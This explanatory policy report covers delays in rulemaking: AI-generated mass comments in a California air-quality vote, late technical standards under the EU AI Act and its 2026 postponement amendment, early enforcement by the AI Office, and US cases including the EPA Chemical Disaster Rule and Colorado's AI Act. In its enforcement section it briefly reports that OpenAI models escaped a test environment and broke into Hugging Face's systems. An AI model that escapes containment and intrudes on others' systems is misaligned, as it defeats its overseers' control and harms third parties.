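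The Ombudsman's annual report also criticises the Commission for taking too long over applications to use particularly dangerous chemicals. The Commission rejected a recommendation to dismiss incomplete applications promptly, which would have stopped the applicants from using the substances. The same manufacturer could therefore benefit from both a rushed law that reduces its reporting and a slow decision on the chemicals it uses.

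### Comments generated with AI

AI makes comments easier to write, but officials still have to read them or deal with them some other way. The best-documented recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, the air-quality authority for the Los Angeles area. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed fees starting at $100 on new gas furnaces and $50 on new gas water heaters, to encourage people to buy electric ones. The authority estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

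The board of a California air authority usually receives a handful of comments on a proposal. For one set of proposed rules, it received tens of thousands of emails, and more than 20,000 of the opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five on 6 June 2025. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the authority's security staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

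Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 messages were false, and people who had not sent a message may have been more likely to reply. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so a response rate of about 4% would account for all the messages. It is also unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick offers tools that write a different letter for each person, but it did not answer the newspaper's questions. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it helped residents contact the board about expensive rules, but he did not say who had paid for it.

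The headline's claim that the comments "swayed" the decision is plausible but unproven. People inside the authority thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any penalties on gas appliances, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about cost. The board still voted, so any effect the emails had was on the outcome, not the timing. CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (February 2026) reported demands for an investigation into whether the campaign had broken the law. It also described similar allegations about CiviClick in disputes over gas infrastructure in North Carolina, where local officials said constituents had denied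 sending messages.

The same technique could slow a federal rule more directly. An agency can answer 20,000 copies of one form letter with one paragraph. If AI writes 20,000 different letters, staff have to check whether any of them raises a new point, because a court may later ask why the agency did not answer that point. Agencies can also use AI to sort comments, but someone still has to decide which points need a reply. A lobbyist who wanted to delay the rule might need only a few hundred letters, each raising a different technical objection.

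AI can also make consultations more equal. A two-person organisation can use it to compare two drafts overnight and prepare a detailed response, which might reduce the 150 hours in the earlier example to a few days' work. That would help with written comments, but not with workshops the organisation cannot attend. But if many more people respond as a result, officials will need more time or rely more on summaries. The European Ombudsman's office received 54% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, and Anjinho has contacted other EU bodies that handle complaints to discuss the effects of generative AI and possible new ways of working.

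## Rules that cannot apply until technical standards are written

The AI Act states the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms. A company that sells hiring software, for example, must train it on "sufficiently representative" data and achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act does not specify which groups the data should represent, how to measure accuracy or what score is high enough. Harmonised technical standards are supposed to turn such phrases into procedures and tests that a company can carry out and an inspector can check. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and they were still mostly unfinished in late 2026. By comparison, experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models in a little over nine months.

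The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment, which is the check that a system complies before it goes on sale.

### Whether a duty can apply without a standard

Companies that wanted the duties postponed argued that nobody could comply with rules whose technical details did not yet exist. This argument is legally weak because using a standard is voluntary, and the 2024 Act set a fixed date for the duties whether or not standards were ready. A company without a standard must still manage its system's risks and examine its data, but it has to choose its own methods and be able to justify them. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 without harmonised standards, although companies did have the code of practice.

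Without a standard to follow, a company loses the presumption of compliance. It then has to show on its own that its system complies, which Smith, a standards specialist, calls more complex and costly. It may also have to redo the work if a later standard requires different tests. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to manage that risk more easily than a start-up can.

The cost of a missing standard also depends on the product. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, makers of hiring and credit systems assess their own products whether or not standards exist. Makers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must pay an outside body to assess the system. Smith describes a similar problem under the EU's radio equipment law, where nearly all manufacturers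 had to plan for expensive outside assessment of their compliance with certain cybersecurity duties until the standards were ready in 2025.

Companies could not use an existing international standard instead. The best-known candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because its concept of risk and overall aim were too different. Much of the preparation, however, did not depend on any standard. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, advised clients to start on data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing, so that later standards would require only incremental changes. The companies' argument is therefore much stronger for exact tests and thresholds than for the duties as a whole.

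### How the joint committee works

CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to take part through their own country's standards body. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, counts hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. In its own survey in spring 2025, the committee put the number of eligible participants at 195.

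Five working groups each cover part of the subject. Experts in each group comment on a draft, and an editor proposes an answer to every comment. Experts who disagree with an answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the group discusses. Standards groups can reach consensus without unanimity, but they are expected to try to resolve every serious objection, so a few persistent experts can take up a lot of time.

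A finished draft goes to a public enquiry. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments, and that 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as trade unions and consumer groups, can also comment. To pass, a draft needs support from enough countries, representing enough of the population. The working group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again before publication.

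Even after CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission must assess it before referencing it in the *Official Journal*. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers, and since late 2025 they have checked each requested standard before its public enquiry. This check adds a step but may save time if it prevents the Commission from rejecting a finished standard.

### Two missed deadlines

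The Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025 for the standards, which would have left companies about 15 months to study them before the first high-risk duties began in August 2026. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission adopted a new request and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were to begin. Even if the committee had met this deadline, companies would have had no time to prepare. They would also have had no presumption of compliance at first, because the Commission still had to assess the standards, which took three months for the first one. The Commission had therefore accepted a gap between the duties and the standards more than a year before the duties were due.

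The committee did not expect to meet the second deadline in full either. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which the committee's secretariat presented to national governments that September, projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. A month later, CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the fourth quarter.

The drafts got stuck at different points:

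| Draft | What held it up | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | National bodies voted it down in January 2026 | Reference published in October 2026 |
| Risk management | More than 400 reconsideration requests in late 2025 | Public enquiry in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | The Commission asked for changes in late 2025 and the drafters rewrote it | Public enquiry in May 2026 |
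| Logging, transparency and human oversight | New scope and further disputed points in late 2025 | National copy of the draft dated July 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts not expected until about the end of 2025 | Due to reach the Commission by mid-June 2026 |

The experts in the working group agreed unanimously on the draft quality management standard in October 2025, but it failed to win enough support from countries at the public enquiry. The countries in favour were too few and represented too small a share of the population, and the draft attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The group met in London for five days in March to discuss the comments still in dispute, and the revised standard passed its formal vote in June.

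CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's reference to it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As of early December 2026, it appears to be the only standard with legal effect under the EU AI Act. In July, Luxembourg's Portail Qualité still listed the risk management and trustworthiness standards as under development. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* forecasts that the cybersecurity standard will be published in January 2027, after the end-of-2026 target. The draft of that standard reached public enquiry more than eight months late.

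The quality management standard took about eight and a half months from the start of its enquiry to adoption, and almost a year to be referenced in the *Official Journal*. At the same pace, drafts that went out in May 2026 would gain legal effect around April 2027, more than eight months after the original date for hiring and credit systems but seven months before the new date. The datasets and bias standards, which started later, will have less time to spare.

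### Why the standards were late

The committee's secretariat gives ordinary reasons for the delay: the standards are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard before. Commission officials told the committee's November 2025 meeting that the delay was largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These explanations are compatible, since a committee can have hundreds of members and still lack people who understand machine learning, EU law and standards drafting well enough to write the text. The group working on datasets was still asking for more contributions that December.

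The Commission has an interest in blaming a lack of expertise, because its own timetable was another cause of the delay. When it made the first request in May 2023, Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and the final text did not appear until July 2024. The committee spent about 14 of its first 23 months writing standards for a law that could still change. Starting early was probably right, since waiting would have left only nine months. But neither schedule was realistic for areas that, as Smith says, had no established practice to write down.

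Standards for other EU laws have also been delayed. Smith cites those for medical devices and machinery, as well as a revision of the cement standard that has been under way for more than a decade, and suggests that AI may be harder to standardize than cement. Given these cases, deliberate obstruction isn't needed to explain the delay in AI standards, though it remains possible.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that, according to the committee's survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of its experts. The Commission also argued that technical standards need industry's expertise and that companies are their main users.

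The survey is weak evidence on this point. Only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, and according to the newsletter they may not be representative. Some independents may be consultants with technology companies as clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent. In a head count, a company's full-time standards specialist also counts the same as a charity's part-time volunteer. The EU gives the trade union confederation about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI. A Commission evaluation found that the length of the process and the cost of taking part were among the main difficulties for such groups.

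Still, other groups have influence in JTC 21. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ANEC helped with the quality management standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

Large companies also have mixed motives. Late standards strengthened the case for postponing the duties, but a company whose own methods become part of a standard can comply cheaply. Determining whether companies slowed the work would require knowing who filed the 400 reconsideration requests on risk management, but the committee's working documents are confidential. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

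European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, but she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then the standards committee had been working for more than five years.

### The attempt to speed things up

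On 30 September 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that until the standards requested by the Commission had been through public enquiry, JTC 21 could not register any other new projects. Two weeks later they took more unusual steps, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts "for information and final comments". If a draft passed its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a second vote.

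According to CMS, several committee members objected that a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps would weaken the "core principle of consensus" and could seriously harm standardisation. The six drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which were among the hardest subjects to agree on and matter especially to people whom a hiring or credit system might treat unfairly. The committee's chair then prepared a plan for carrying out the decision, taking the experts' concerns into account.

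CEN and CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that everyone could still comment during the public enquiry. But if a draft passed and skipped the second vote, the committee would deal with those comments only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group that found a serious flaw during the enquiry could therefore see the text published uncorrected. Companies might then rely on it for the presumption of compliance until the committee finished a revision. Work on the revision was to begin immediately, but the committee's record gives little reason to expect it to finish quickly.

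The faster procedure had mixed results. The quality management standard, which was not one of the six, did not benefit because it failed its enquiry and needed the second vote. That vote also gave the committee a chance to fix the text. In February 2026 the newsletter reported that work on the standards had sped up significantly, and several drafts reached their enquiries that year. Some of that progress may have come from stricter time limits on settling comments, which the committee adopted in November, or from work that was nearly done anyway. None of the standards was ready for companies to rely on by August.

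### The Commission's own late guidance

The Commission also missed a deadline that did not depend on the committee. Article 6 of the Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. The guidelines matter because a system used in a listed area can still escape the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that ranks job applicants is clearly covered, but a tool that only puts applications into a common format may not be.

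Less than two months before the 2 February deadline for its guidelines, the Commission was still collecting views on how to classify systems as high-risk. It held online workshops on 10, 11 and 12 December 2025, covering regulated products, then areas such as employment and education, then biometrics and policing. It did not publish the guidelines by the deadline.

Some companies had a more basic problem than the missing standards. They did not know whether their products were high-risk, so they could not decide whether to spend money on meeting the duties. The Commission has less of an excuse for this than for the missing standards. It had to consult national governments' representatives on the European AI Board, but it did not need consensus among hundreds of experts or a vote of national standards bodies. The questions were difficult, and a hasty answer could have exempted dangerous systems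 or covered harmless ones, but the Commission had known the date since the Act was adopted in 2024.

### From a late document to a later law

On 19 November 2025, during the committee's meeting in Copenhagen, the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates after which the duties would apply regardless. At the meeting, its representatives were pressing the experts to keep to their tight timetable. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was "aware and concerned" about the delay, but at that stage it did not plan to write its own common specifications in place of the missing standards.

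Under the original law, a company with no standard to follow in August 2026 would still have had to comply, at greater cost, so it had some reason to want the standards finished. Under the proposal, a late standard would instead have postponed the company's duties, up to the final dates. An expert who filed another objection, or a national body that voted against a draft, might therefore have delayed the law as well as the standard, even if the objection was sound and the delay unintended.

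Parliament and the Council chose new fixed dates in the July 2026 amendment instead, so slow work on the standards no longer postpones the duties automatically. But the committee's lateness had already helped to justify 16 more months for hiring and credit systems. Nobody had to show that companies could not meet the duties in some other way, or that each missing standard was equally important. The amendment postponed all the high-risk requirements together, even though the quality management standard was adopted three weeks before the original date and the work on datasets and bias was much further behind.

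## Postponing duties and enforcement after a law is adopted

Before the best-known company letters appeared, some EU governments already wanted to pause the AI Act. Poland raised the idea at a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Later that month, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked the EU to freeze its plans for enforcing the Act.

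Kristersson's demand prompted the start-up letter of 30 June. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) reports that Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish healthcare company Kry, drafted it within days. Its supporters argued that small companies would suffer most. Julia Elf, who co-founded a newer company with Schildt, said "the bigger players will probably be fine" because they can afford lawyers and compliance staff. The signatories denied that they wanted "delay for delay's sake".

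The executives who wrote on 3 July asked for a two-year "clock-stop". The venture capital firm General Catalyst organised their letter, and the signatories included Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the bank BNP Paribas, which are better known for using AI than for selling it. *More than 100 companies like ASML, Airbus, Mistral Ask EU to Delay* (2025), a blog post that quotes the letter at length, shows that they wanted time for companies to implement the rules properly and for "further simplification of the new rules". They therefore also hoped to change the law during the delay.

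The Commission refused the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, as quoted in The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* described the refusal more cautiously, as the Commission's position "at this stage". On 9 July, 52 civil society organisations, experts and academics urged the Commission to hold firm, in a letter published in EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025).

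The next duties due to take effect, those for general-purpose models, began on 2 August 2025, as the Commission had promised. But on 19 November, 138 days after Regnier's statement, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The November proposal tied the starting dates to a Commission decision that standards, guidelines and other support were ready. The duties would have begun six months after that decision for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, and twelve months after it for AI in regulated products. If the Commission made no such decision, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

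This addressed the complaint that companies could not comply without standards, but it made planning difficult. A company selling hiring software might have had only six months' notice of its deadline. Industry also wanted more than extra time, and Euronews (2025) quotes an industry group complaining that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for models with systemic risk. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech".

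Parliament's negotiating position replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. It passed by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the final law kept fixed dates. The Commission had proposed the same two dates as the latest possible start, so fixing them ruled out an earlier one.

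Companies gained certainty, and losing the chance of an earlier start probably did the public little harm. The Commission would have had to declare everything ready before June 2027 for the hiring duties to start earlier. Most of the standards were unlikely to have legal effect before about April 2027, so the conditional start might have brought the duties forward by two months or not at all.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on what else to change. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes how one round of talks collapsed over the requirements for machinery and medical devices. If the talks had failed for good, the high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August 2026. The people who most wanted a delay therefore had the most to lose from a breakdown, which strengthened the bargaining position of anyone who could accept the original date.

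The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The text appeared in the *Official Journal* on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Legislators justified the hurried schedule by citing the "imminent general application" of the Act.

The law firm Cooley lists the dates that moved:

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
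| High-risk AI in sensitive areas, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Each country's "sandbox", where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

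Legislators did not change other dates. The Act's bans on especially harmful practices had applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, as planned, companies had to start labelling deepfakes and telling people when they were talking to a chatbot, and the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause.

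Once the law was open for amendment, legislators changed its substance as well as its dates. They exempted most machinery from direct application of the Act and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by August 2028. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so the high-risk duties will often not apply to AI that only assists users or improves performance. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough; they only have to take measures that help staff learn about it.

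Other changes were stricter or blocked a concession. The Commission had wanted to end registration for systems whose makers judge them not to be high-risk, but Parliament and the Council insisted on keeping a simplified version. They also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, and gave the AI Office new powers to inspect companies and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. A company that lobbies to postpone a law by amendment therefore risks stricter rules elsewhere in the text.

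### Who paid for the change of date

Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already paid for staff, audits and documentation and got no compensation, while those that had done little saved money. Caroli and Uuk had warned in July 2025 that further delays would "penalize early movers that acted in good faith".

The timing made this worse. The Commission's firm refusal in July 2025 gave companies a reason to start preparing. Then, for more than seven months, from 19 November until the Council's vote on 29 June, they could not be sure which of two deadlines would apply. The May deal made the later date very likely, but it came only 87 days before the original deadline. A company that needed a year to prepare would have had to spend most of the money by then.

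The postponement also makes companies less likely to believe the next date. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing on time costs a company €2 million it could otherwise put off, and that being unready would cost it €5 million in lost sales and rushed work. Preparing makes sense if the company thinks the date has more than a 40% chance of holding. A company that put the chance at 60% before the postponement and 30% after it would have prepared for 2026 but will wait in 2027.

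If many companies reason like this, few will be ready in December 2027, and lobbyists can use this to argue for another postponement. Legislators saw some of this risk and, in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), asked the Commission to have standards and guidance in place in time "to avoid further delays". The regulation sets no penalty or automatic consequence if the Commission is late again.

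It is hard to know how much companies' expectations have changed. Law firms are telling clients to keep preparing, and Cooley advises, "Do not stand down on compliance planning." Early preparation isn't wasted, since a company that has documented its training data will still need those documents in 2027. Its main loss is the advantage it expected over slower competitors.

### Whether the postponement was justified

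Legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date would raise costs too much because so much of the preparation was late. Their case is strongest for products that need an outside assessment before sale. Few organisations had been approved to carry out these assessments, and a company that couldn't find an approved assessor would have been unable to lawfully sell even a well-designed product.

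Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Raposo criticizes the law's design. The standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one may be nearly useless in another. Companies may face overlapping assessments under several laws. It is still unclear how the AI Office, data protection authorities and other regulators will work together. A start-up that doesn't know which procedure applies to its product may still not know in December 2027.

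AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions, says in *The AI Omnibus*, jointly with several other European organisations, that the amendment "should not have happened", because some of the Act's most important safeguards had not yet started to apply. They think the Commission should have spent the time on guidance, resources, enforcement and standards.

Raposo is probably too pessimistic about the standards, most of which have a reasonable chance of being ready by the new date. The amendment also allows one body to carry out some overlapping assessments together, though, as Raposo points out, this depends on having enough qualified bodies. Raposo is more convincing about the division of work between regulators, which extra months do not settle.

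The two critics want very different laws, but both expected the EU to use the time better. The delay also leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the new protections for another 16 months, while the systems used to judge them become more capable.

### Duties without penalties

For general-purpose models, the EU instead started providers' duties on schedule but delayed enforcement for a year. According to the European Commission, providers still had to notify it of their most advanced models during that year, and the AI Office discussed with them how to handle systemic risks better. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the approach that year as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so this is a view from the companies' side.

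A year without fines gives a new authority time to learn and lets companies make honest mistakes, but a company willing to ignore the law risks little until the year ends. Still, a company that prepares on time knows that its competitors have the same legal duties, whereas the makers of hiring systems have no high-risk duties until December 2027.

The EU could perhaps have treated the high-risk duties the same way, starting them in August 2026 and postponing only the fines. That would have kept some pressure on companies and rewarded the ones that had prepared. It would not have helped a manufacturer that needed an outside assessment and couldn't get one, because selling the product would still have been illegal. Companies might also have feared lawsuits from customers or competitors over duties that were already binding. The EU could have dealt with the first problem by also postponing the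 duties themselves, but only for products that need outside assessment.

### Exemptions for what is already on the market

General-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company could in principle gain by releasing a model in July 2025 instead of August. In practice the advantage seems to have been small. OpenAI released GPT-5, its most important model that year, on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. Two extra years for a leading model may be worth little to a company that will soon replace it with one that isn't exempt. The exemption matters more for models that anyone can download, since people may go on using them for years.

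The incentive is stronger for high-risk systems. According to the 2026 amendment, the exemption covers a whole "type and model". If a company lawfully sells a single unit before the duties begin, even just before, it can go on selling identical units afterwards with no additional obligations or certificates.

The exemption applies only if a system's design does not change significantly, which may make it less valuable for AI than for most products, because AI companies update their software constantly. Replacing the language model inside a hiring tool could well count as a significant change, but a long series of small updates is harder to classify. The rule gives companies a reason to describe changes as minor, or to keep an old design when a safer one is available. Systems intended for public authorities get a limited exemption, because the 2024 Act already required them to comply by August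 2030 whatever their age.

American air-pollution law shows how long an exemption of this kind can matter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments required modern pollution controls on new power plants but generally exempted existing plants until their owners made major changes. Because a replacement plant would need the expensive controls, owners had a reason to keep old plants running. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that generating units dating from 1978 or earlier produced 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels in 2010 but 75% of the sulphur dioxide. The older units emitted more than three and a half times as much per megawatt-hour as the newer ones.

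The exemption was not the only cause, since older units were more likely to burn coal and a new plant is expensive with or without pollution controls. But owners and regulators spent years in court over whether particular projects were major changes or routine maintenance. The phrase "significant change" could lead to similar disputes in the EU. An AI system is unlikely to last as long as a coal plant, so the damage should be smaller.

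Legislators can keep exemptions for existing products short or refuse them altogether. In the same 2026 amendment, they gave existing generative AI systems only four extra months to start marking their output and did not exempt existing "nudification" apps from the new ban.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The two figures may overlap, and neither is large for an office that supervises some of the world's richest companies. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at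 least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

The office can get outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and whistleblowers using a confidential channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The 2026 amendment also requires the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff, but doesn't specify how many.

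On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. It asked the providers of the most capable models additional questions about systemic risk. Lawfare had raised the question of whether the office would request information routinely or only in exceptional cases, and these early requests suggest it will do so routinely. However, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported in late August that the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct.

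By October the pace had drawn criticism, and Uuk (2026) collected much of it in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He had worried about the office's capacity from the start, and in August had asked it not to spend its energy on "niche concerns". The New York Times reported that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement, and that the office's AI safety unit had about 40 people.

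In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its powers, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The critics often mention this incident, but earlier enforcement might not have helped much, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also describes an open letter from three research and advocacy organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The organisations want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, to fine companies or remove models from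 the market. They also want it to build the capacity to check what companies tell it, since the strictest duties depend largely on companies' own statements.

Four months is a short time to judge an enforcement agency. The Commission opened its first formal case under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. Starting with questions is also sensible for an authority that may have to defend its decisions in court. But if an AI case takes two years, the company will probably have replaced the model several times before the case ends.

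The Commission may also have political reasons for caution. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi (2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*) that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. If fear of that reaction delays a case, outsiders will find it hard to tell, because the Commission can always ask the company more questions.

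### The Chemical Disaster Rule

The EU's legislators could postpone the high-risk duties because they had the power to change the law. An American agency has less freedom to postpone a final rule, as the Environmental Protection Agency found in 2018.

In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, the EPA published the Chemical Disaster Rule. It was partly a response to a 2013 explosion at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, which killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The rule required companies that handle dangerous chemicals to coordinate more closely with local emergency services, investigate accidents more thoroughly and, in some cases, consider safer technologies. The Trump administration suspended the rule for 90 days after industry groups asked the EPA to reconsider it. In June 2017 the agency delayed it for another 20 months, until February 2019.

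The Clean Air Act lets the EPA suspend a rule for up to three months while it reconsiders it. The agency argued that its general power to make rules and set their dates allowed a longer delay, but a federal appeals court in Washington struck the delay down in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA* (2018). The court held that the agency could not use a general power to avoid a specific limit set by Congress. It also found that the agency had not properly explained why it was giving up safety benefits it had identified only months earlier, and that wanting more time to reconsider was not a good enough reason.

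The challengers won, but their victory shortened the delay by only five months. The rule took effect in September 2018, about 18 months after its original date. Companies had until 2021 to meet many of the larger requirements, and in December 2019 the EPA repealed most of those before they applied, this time following the full rulemaking procedure. The original rule's long, lawful preparation period therefore helped opponents more than the unlawful delay did. The EPA brought back a number of the requirements in 2024, under President Biden.

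### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's legislators, like the EU's, could change the date in their own law. In May 2024 the state enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations publicly when he signed it, and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

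An attempt to amend the Colorado law failed in the spring of 2025. Legislators tried again that August, in a special session called mainly to deal with the state budget. They could not agree on the substance, so they only postponed the law's effective date, to 30 June 2026. Delay is often the easiest compromise, because people who want a weaker law and people who want to keep the existing one both prefer it to losing.

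The five-month delay covered the entire next regular legislative session. In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments, and relies more on telling people about automated decisions and explaining unfavourable ones.

Companies had complained that the 2024 act was vague and expensive to follow, and the replacement may be easier to enforce. But any company that wrote impact assessments for the February 2026 deadline did work that the state no longer requires, and companies that ignored the act avoided that expense. Companies that waited therefore gained more from Colorado's two short delays than from the EU's single long one, because most of the EU's high-risk duties are still in the law.

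## Telling strategy from ordinary slowness

Companies that ignored Colorado's first AI act gained from its postponements, but gaining from a delay does not prove that someone caused it. Lawyers and political scientists have argued for more than thirty years about why American rulemaking is slow. Most have studied agencies rather than companies, and have found that agencies sometimes delay their own rules on purpose.

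### How agencies choose their timing

Congress, the president or the courts may overturn a rule that an agency issues at the wrong moment. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter argues that agencies hurry when the political climate favours a rule and otherwise stall, hoping the climate will improve.

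Potter tested this on more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus, using event history analysis. This method estimates how likely an unfinished rule is to be completed at each point, given how long it has been pending and conditions at the time. It suits the question because the politics can change while a rule is pending.

The rules slowed by a statistically significant amount, though not necessarily a large one, when the president, Congress or the courts were more inclined to disagree with the agency. Potter adds in *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* that the complexity of the rules did not explain the pattern, so the agencies weren't just taking more care over difficult ones.

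Disagreements inside an agency also affect its pace. Feinstein and Wood (2023) used campaign donations to estimate the political views of appointees and career staff in 47 agencies over 34 years. Agencies where the two groups' views were far apart tended to take longer over rules and to accept comments after the deadline. They think both practices give appointees more time to collect advice from outsiders who share their politics.

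These findings make it harder to blame industry for a particular delay. If a rule stalls after lobbyists visit the agency, officials may have had their own reasons to stop. Or they may have stopped because they expected the lobbyists' allies in Congress to punish them, in which case the companies caused the delay without having to ask for it.

### The ossification debate

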